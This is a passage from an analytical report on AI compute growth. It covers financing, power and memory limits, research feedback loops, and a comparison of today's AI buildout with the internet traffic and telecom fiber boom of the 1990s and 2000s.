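Most of this debt depends on support from suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, will cover losses on $30 billion of the first loan if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centers. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on the part it does not support. The unsupported part is also repaid later, so Broadcom's support explains only some of the difference in interest rates.

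Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers, which seems right for the next year or two. But growth funded by borrowing can end more suddenly than growth funded by earnings, because lenders can change their minds within weeks. Investors are already showing signs of caution. CryptoPotato reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% and Meta's 7% after their third-quarter results. Alphabet still expects a significant increase in capital spending in 2027, and its July filing listed more than $800 billion in purchase commitments.

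### Power, memory and construction time

More spending cannot immediately add capacity if suppliers cannot deliver it. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because of delays in what it called "third party capacity deliveries", according to Fitzgerald.

AI's electricity demand grows more slowly than its compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity per watt at the largest site has therefore risen about 1.4× a year. If the whole industry improved at that rate and its compute grew 2.5× a year, its power use would grow about 1.75× a year, or more than ninefold in four years. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

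High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to the processor, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A shortage of it can therefore raise chip prices or hold back production even when factories have spare capacity for processors. A shortage would also limit the number of agents companies can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models.

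The largest data centers take about two years to build, so a surge in demand in 2027 could not add many of them before 2029. Until then, customers would compete for the capacity already under construction. This competition may have started. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could process was growing 3–4× a year, while demand was growing about 10×.

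### How revenue and cheaper compute could speed up growth

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps developers make better models. This feedback loop already affects what the leading developers spend. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

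Growth in the world's AI compute can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Suppose two developers together have 15% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while everyone else's grows 2.2× a year. The total grows 2.5× in the first year, 2.6× in the second, 2.9× in the third and 3.1× in the fourth, because the two developers' share keeps rising.

That can happen only if chipmakers raise output fast enough. If the total keeps growing 2.5× a year, the two developers have to take chips that would have gone to others. Everyone else's compute then grows 2.2× in the first year but only 1.6× in the third, and shrinks by almost 90% in the fourth. The data so far look more like this case, since new compute has kept growing about 2.5× a year while revenue growth and rental prices have risen. But revenue growth was fastest in 2026, and many of the chips and data centers ordered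 in response will not be running until 2027 or 2028.

The rapid growth in revenue may also be temporary. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI compares the success of coding agents with that of ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to 3× in 2024. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Epoch AI warns that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this slowdown literally.

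Cheaper compute can raise total spending if buyers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) sees it in AI, where usage is rising faster than costs are falling. The response has to be large to explain the growth in chip sales. If a dollar buys 1.45× as much compute each year and buyers always respond in the same proportion, the amount they buy grows by

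1.45^η

where *η* is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. Growth of 2.5× a year would require *η* to be about 2.5. Better models, which make each unit of compute more useful, probably explain much of the growth instead.

In this formula, a steady fall in prices leads to steady growth. For growth to accelerate, prices would have to fall faster each year or buyers would have to become more responsive to price. Higher rental prices currently tend to slow growth, though better software can still make each answer cheaper.

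### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI systems now help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any more human researchers or computing power. In their model, that requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

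return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 ECI points when its compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

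The threshold for the remaining number is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would require about a ninefold gain.

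Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research requires computing power for experiments as well as labor. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

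The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, counting every stage of development. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3× a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort grows 5× a year, the original threshold rises to about 23%. Two of the paper's researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

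The loop could also produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow as the other process came to use nearly all the compute.

Early evidence suggests that AI agents make the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already made 33 times faster. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. The test was hard because people had probably already found most of the easy improvements.

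Fast progress alone does not show that AI is driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which the benefits of better AI arrive after a delay. Capabilities can grow quickly below the threshold if the field is rapidly gaining people and money, and the effect of crossing it may not be visible for some time.

### Faster research is not faster chip production

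A self-sustaining acceleration in research would not necessarily increase the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues hold computing power fixed in their basic model. If algorithms improved 10× a year instead of 3×, developers could do much more with the same chips, but the number of H100-equivalents sold that year might not change.

Better algorithms could increase chip production indirectly. More useful models would bring in more revenue and encourage companies to order more chips, and AI could help engineers design better ones. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the research loop partly because they expect these economic loops to be slower. Manufacturers would still have to expand factories and memory plants, and utilities would have to connect new power supplies.

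Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. So far this loss is small compared with the $720–740 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

A shortage of chips could slow research in turn. Some algorithmic improvements help only very large models, so developers need more compute to benefit from them fully. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capabilities once developers stop adding compute. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, however quickly AI can suggest them.

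A forecast of AI capabilities has to allow for a sudden change in the pace of research, while a forecast of chip supply for the next two years can rely more on orders and construction plans. If research accelerated, purchase commitments and rental prices would probably rise well before the total amount of installed compute grew any faster.

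## Whether internet history is a sound baseline for AI

Orders and construction plans help forecasters for about two years. Beyond that they need a baseline, and internet traffic is a tempting one because its long record includes a burst and what came afterward. The argument for using it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After the burst of 1995–96, internet traffic returned to its long-run growth rate.
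2. AI compute and AI traffic are the same kind of quantity as internet traffic.
3. AI will therefore grow at the internet's long-run rate.

The argument fails for compute because traffic growth fell back after the burst and then kept falling, and because the decisions behind chip sales are very different from the habits behind traffic. Internet history is a good reason to expect a burst to end, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen or how fast growth will be afterward.

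### The rate that traffic returned to

Internet traffic fit the steady-growth baseline for about five years. In *Bytes and bits*, Odlyzko (2002) estimated US backbone traffic at 40,000–70,000 TB in December 2001, which was 27 to 47 times the December 1996 figure. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by 32.

Growth then slowed to 50–60% a year by about 2008 and is mostly 15–30% now, so "the internet's long-run rate" has meant something different in each decade. Over four years, traffic grows 16-fold if it doubles every year, 5- to 6.6-fold at 50–60% a year, and only about twofold at 20% a year.

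Even a well-placed skeptic probably overestimated how much internet traffic growth would slow. Vint Cerf, an early architect of the internet and then a WorldCom executive, expected growth as low as 40% in 2003, according to Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. US traffic grew by an average of 60–76% a year between 2000 and 2006.

The US burst is also only one case, and bursts can end differently. ARPANET traffic went from growing more than sixfold a year to growing 25% a year. South Korea's burst around 2000 gave way to roughly yearly doubling, but it came from the same technology as the US burst, so it adds little independent evidence.

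AI training compute grew about 1.5× a year until around 2010. Growth then sped up to more than 4× a year with the arrival of deep learning, and it has not returned to the earlier rate. A forecaster in 2013 who expected a return to the long-run rate would have been wrong for more than a decade. Estimates of chip sales begin in 2022, so they provide no earlier growth rate that sales could return to.

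### Why compute is a different kind of quantity

Internet traffic reflects the combined habits of billions of people, who each have a limited number of hours in a day. Odlyzko used modem speeds and the time people spent online to show that traffic had not doubled every three months since 1994.

Compute has no such limit per person, since one user can run many agents at once. Its growth depends on how much a few companies decide to invest, so the equivalent check compares their spending with the size of the whole economy. That spending will have to grow more slowly before it gets that large, but forecasters can't tell from this whether compute will then grow 2× a year or 1.2×.

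A few companies can also change their plans much faster than billions of users can. Capital spending at the large cloud companies roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it could fall just as quickly if lenders or boards lost confidence.

The closest match to AI chip sales in internet history is therefore the money that carriers spent on fiber and equipment. Traffic roughly doubled in 2001, but by 2002 most of the long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy, and Dreazen thought it would be virtually impossible for a new fiber company to raise funds. A supplier that forecast its fiber sales from traffic growth would have missed the crash in spending.

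AI traffic on public networks is much more like earlier internet traffic. Most of it still goes to a person at a screen, and a popular new application does not have to raise the overall growth rate. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* describes the file-sharing program Napster, which spread across university networks in 1999 and 2000, as the kind of disruption that kept traffic doubling each year. The paper argues that traffic needs a steady supply of such applications just to maintain its growth rate. AI may be the next such application. The current growth rate of public traffic is a reasonable baseline for its total, AI included, but a poor one for the data that agents exchange with other software, because that exchange doesn't need a person watching and much of it stays on private networks.

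### Borrowing the rate or the shape

A forecaster can borrow the internet's growth rate or the shape of its growth curve, in which a burst gives way to slower growth. AI chip sales provide a small test. Quarterly sales rose 4.2-fold between the first quarter of 2024, just after the surge of 2023, and the third quarter of 2025. The table compares this rise with the predictions of simple rules.

| Rule applied in early 2024 | Growth factor per year | Growth over 18 months |
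|---|---|---|
| The surge of 2023 continues | 5.9× | 14× |
| Internet traffic in the 1990s | 2× | 2.8× |
| International internet traffic, 2022–26 | 1.24× | 1.4× |
| Actual chip sales | 2.6× | 4.2× |

The surge ended, as the shape of internet growth would suggest. But growth settled at a rate that no one would have predicted from either period of internet history, and even a forecast based on the 1990s rate was a third too low.

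The shape of the internet's growth carries over to AI better because growth slows when the temporary changes driving it end. The internet's burst came largely from one-time changes, such as the move from text to pictures. AI compute has also grown partly through changes that cannot continue indefinitely, including longer training runs, lower-precision arithmetic and the largest developers' rising share of the world's chips.

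It is much harder to infer from past bursts how long rapid growth in AI will last. The bursts on the ARPANET and the US backbones each lasted about two years and the surge in chip sales lasted about one, while the faster growth that began with deep learning has lasted more than fifteen. Because bursts end, a forecaster can reasonably lower the bottom of the forecast range, but estimating when this growth will slow requires other evidence, such as limits on financing or the length of training runs.

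### Testing forecasting rules on the traffic record

The next table compares three forecasting rules: continuing the latest growth rate, assuming yearly doubling as in the early 1990s, and taking the midpoint of those two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. All the forecasts are calculated from figures in the traffic record. The first three rows use US internet traffic, and the last uses international bandwidth, including private networks.

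| Forecast period | Latest rate | Yearly doubling | Mix | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1994 to end of 1996 | 3.9× | 4× | 3.9× | 92× |
| End of 1996 to end of 2000 | 8,500× | 16× | 370× | 13–23× |
| End of 2000 to end of 2006 | 90× | 64× | 76× | 17–30× |
| 2020 to 2024 | 4.4× | 16× | 8.4× | 3× |

The forecast from 1996 is the famous example of extrapolation failing. Internet traffic grew about 92-fold over 1995–96. Repeating that growth gives an 8,500-fold increase over the next four years, or 10,000-fold if 92 is rounded to 100. Doubling every year gives a 16-fold increase, which is close to what happened.

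But yearly doubling works here only if the forecaster already knows to leave out the burst. Growth averaged 3.4× a year over the whole record, from 1990 to 1996. A forecaster who used that average as the long-run rate would have predicted 130-fold growth by 2000, about seven times the actual growth.

Yearly doubling had also been a very poor forecast two years earlier, when it implied fourfold growth and traffic rose 92-fold. The traffic totals showed no sign of the coming burst. The best warning was the number of web connections at Paxson's laboratory, though the web was then a tiny part of traffic.

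By 2020, internet traffic had long since stopped doubling every year. The latest growth rate, 45%, gave the most accurate forecast, but the pandemic had inflated that rate, and the forecast was almost 50% above the actual figure.

The mix is never the most accurate forecast in this table. It does best when a burst of fast growth only partly fades, as happened with AI training compute. In October 2017, the two obvious candidates were the 3.4-month doubling time of *AI and Compute* and the older doubling time of about two years. By July 2025, the faster rate would have given a forecast 70,000 times too high, and the slower rate one 160 times too low. A rate halfway between them would have given a forecast about 20 times too high, which is still a large error but by far the smallest of the three.

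These few cases were chosen to include bursts, so they can't show which rule is most often the best. They do suggest using an older growth rate if the latest growth came mainly from one-time changes, and the latest rate if growth has drifted for years without such a change. When the causes are unclear, a mix of the two rates can never be the worst of the three options.

### What happened to the fiber

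People who compare AI with the telecom crash usually care less about growth rates than about whether companies are building more than customers will pay for.

The carriers clearly built more fiber than they needed. Dreazen reported a TeleGeography estimate that only 2.7% of the fiber installed in the United States was in use. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level.

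Use would have had to grow 37-fold to fill the fiber. That would have taken 17 months if use doubled every 100 days, as many carriers believed it did, just over five years if it doubled yearly, and about eight or nine years if it grew 50–60% a year. In practice it took longer, because better equipment let each fiber carry more. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that much of the fiber sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other uses absorbed much of the surplus in the early 2010s.

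The 2.7% figure exaggerates the waste, though. Digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it, so a sensible carrier installs many more than it needs at first. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds evidence of excessive entry when it includes routes that US carriers swapped or leased from one another, but not when it counts only the routes they owned.

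Low use does not prove that carriers had built too much. Odlyzko pointed out that people bought fast computers for their quick response and left them idle more than 99% of the time. The collapse in prices and the bankruptcies are better evidence of a surplus.

An accurate demand forecast did not protect Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, from the crash. The company had planned for demand to double about once a year, which was roughly right. It went bankrupt largely because rivals who expected much faster growth also laid cables and drove down prices.

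### The case that AI companies are overbuilding

Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, predicts a crash. He mainly compares AI investment to the share prices and financing of the dot-com years, not to the unused fiber. He argues that revenue will fall far short of what the investment requires, that companies will borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete within two or three years, and that suppliers of turbines and other equipment cannot keep up. He also thinks that larger models have nearly stopped getting better.

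Some of Storm's evidence now looks weaker. He wrote that a glut of AI data centers was already causing price wars, but the cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. He also cited J.P. Morgan's estimate that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on its investment through 2030, and argued that OpenAI could never earn that much from paying users outside Silicon Valley. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached annualized revenue of $105 billion. If that doubled every year, it would pass $650 billion in the spring of 2029. Such growth is far from certain, and the required revenue rises as companies spend more, but reaching it no longer looks impossible. Epoch AI has also found that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2023 than before.

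His worry about debt looks more justified than when he wrote, because the largest cloud companies now spend more than they earn from operations. But his other arguments are in tension, because a large surplus becomes less likely if shortages of equipment and labor keep companies from building the data centers they have planned.

### The case that AI is different

In the blog post *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, Alderson rejects the comparison because most fiber went unused while AI chips are busy. He gives no figure for how busy they are. His evidence is that many providers run short of capacity at peak times, including one large cloud company that told him its free users often got errors. But chips could be overloaded at those hours and idle at night. The rise in rental prices is better evidence, since owners of idle chips would be cutting their prices.

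But full use of AI capacity today is weak evidence against a surplus in three years. In 1997 Mike O'Dell of UUNet said "the capacity crunch is real and will continue for quite some time", according to Dreazen. Parts of the network were short of capacity then, and the glut came later, once carriers had installed all the fiber they had ordered. AI companies responded to the shortage of 2026 by ordering data centers that will mostly start working in 2027 and 2028, so a surplus would probably not be visible before then.

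Alderson also argues that technology made the fiber glut worse in a way that it can't with chips. In 1995 the best equipment could send four to eight signals down one fiber, and by 2000 it could send 128, a 16- to 32-fold gain. Traffic grew 13- to 23-fold between the ends of 1996 and 2000, so carriers could have handled most of the increase by replacing the equipment at each end of their existing fiber. The energy efficiency of AI chips improves only about 40% a year, and a new chip doesn't improve the ones a company already owns.

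Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to get the same result, which is a faster gain than carriers got from sending more signals down each fiber. So far, developers have used this gain to build better models instead of buying fewer chips. If customers became satisfied with the models they had, the same gain would quickly create a surplus of chips.

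Both booms also gave companies a reason to overbuild knowingly. If the internet really grew 16-fold a year, Odlyzko wrote, the first company to establish itself might have an unbeatable advantage, and no price would be too high. Alderson describes the same pressure in AI. He thinks a provider might need three to four times its current capacity in three years, or 30 to 50 times, depending on how quickly people adopt agents. Overbuilding loses a company money but lets it keep competing for customers it would lose by building too little.

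The largest difference between fiber and AI chips is what happens to a surplus. Surplus fiber could still be used ten years later for video streaming. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so a buyer in three years will get 3.3 times as much performance for the same money, and a chip left unused until then will have lost about 70% of its value. Alderson expects demand to absorb a surplus within a few years, and he may be right, but many of the investors who paid for it would still lose heavily.

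Comparisons of the size of the two booms are unreliable. IEEE ComSoc puts spending on fiber at over $100 billion, while Alderson gives about $2 trillion for 1995 to 2000. These figures probably cover different things, and the choice between them can change which boom looks bigger.

### Numbers that only the seller can check

The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days survived partly because outsiders had no measurements to check it against. According to CAIDA, real traffic data ended when NSFNET closed in 1995. Odlyzko thought the best later figures were probably those the US Department of Justice collected while reviewing a proposed merger between WorldCom and Sprint, but they were not public. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in reports by the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission, so those reports were not the independent confirmation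 they appeared to be.

Outsiders could still test whether related claims were possible. In March 2001 UUNet's website said the company had enough 622 Mbps lines to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. O'Dell had said that capacity grew eightfold a year. At that rate, counting back six years from the end of 2000, UUNet would have had about one mile of such lines at the end of 1994. That is equivalent to about 400 miles of ordinary 1.5 Mbps lines, which is absurdly little for a national carrier. Odlyzko's slides give a figure of an eighth of a mile because the calculation includes one year too many.

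Several AI figures also come from companies with an interest in them. Nokia's chief executive, whose company sells network equipment, claims that AI makes up 20% of network traffic. OpenAI is the only source for the figures on its researchers' use of agents. The developers of the leading closed models publish no figures for training compute.

Announced deals can also count the same capacity more than once. If one carrier dug a 1,000-mile route and leased fiber strands to two others, their three network maps would add up to 3,000 miles. Similarly, one AI data center can appear in OpenAI's commitments, Oracle's contracts and Nvidia's orders. Storm also describes money moving in a circle, in which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI pledged to lease millions of Nvidia's chips.

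Chip sales figures are more trustworthy than internet traffic figures because a chip is counted only once and both the buyer and the seller record its sale. Published accounts can be false, as WorldCom's were by more than $7.4 billion. But an analyst can compare Nvidia's revenue with its customers' capital spending, and both with the rental price of chips, while no similar checks were possible for internet traffic in 1998.
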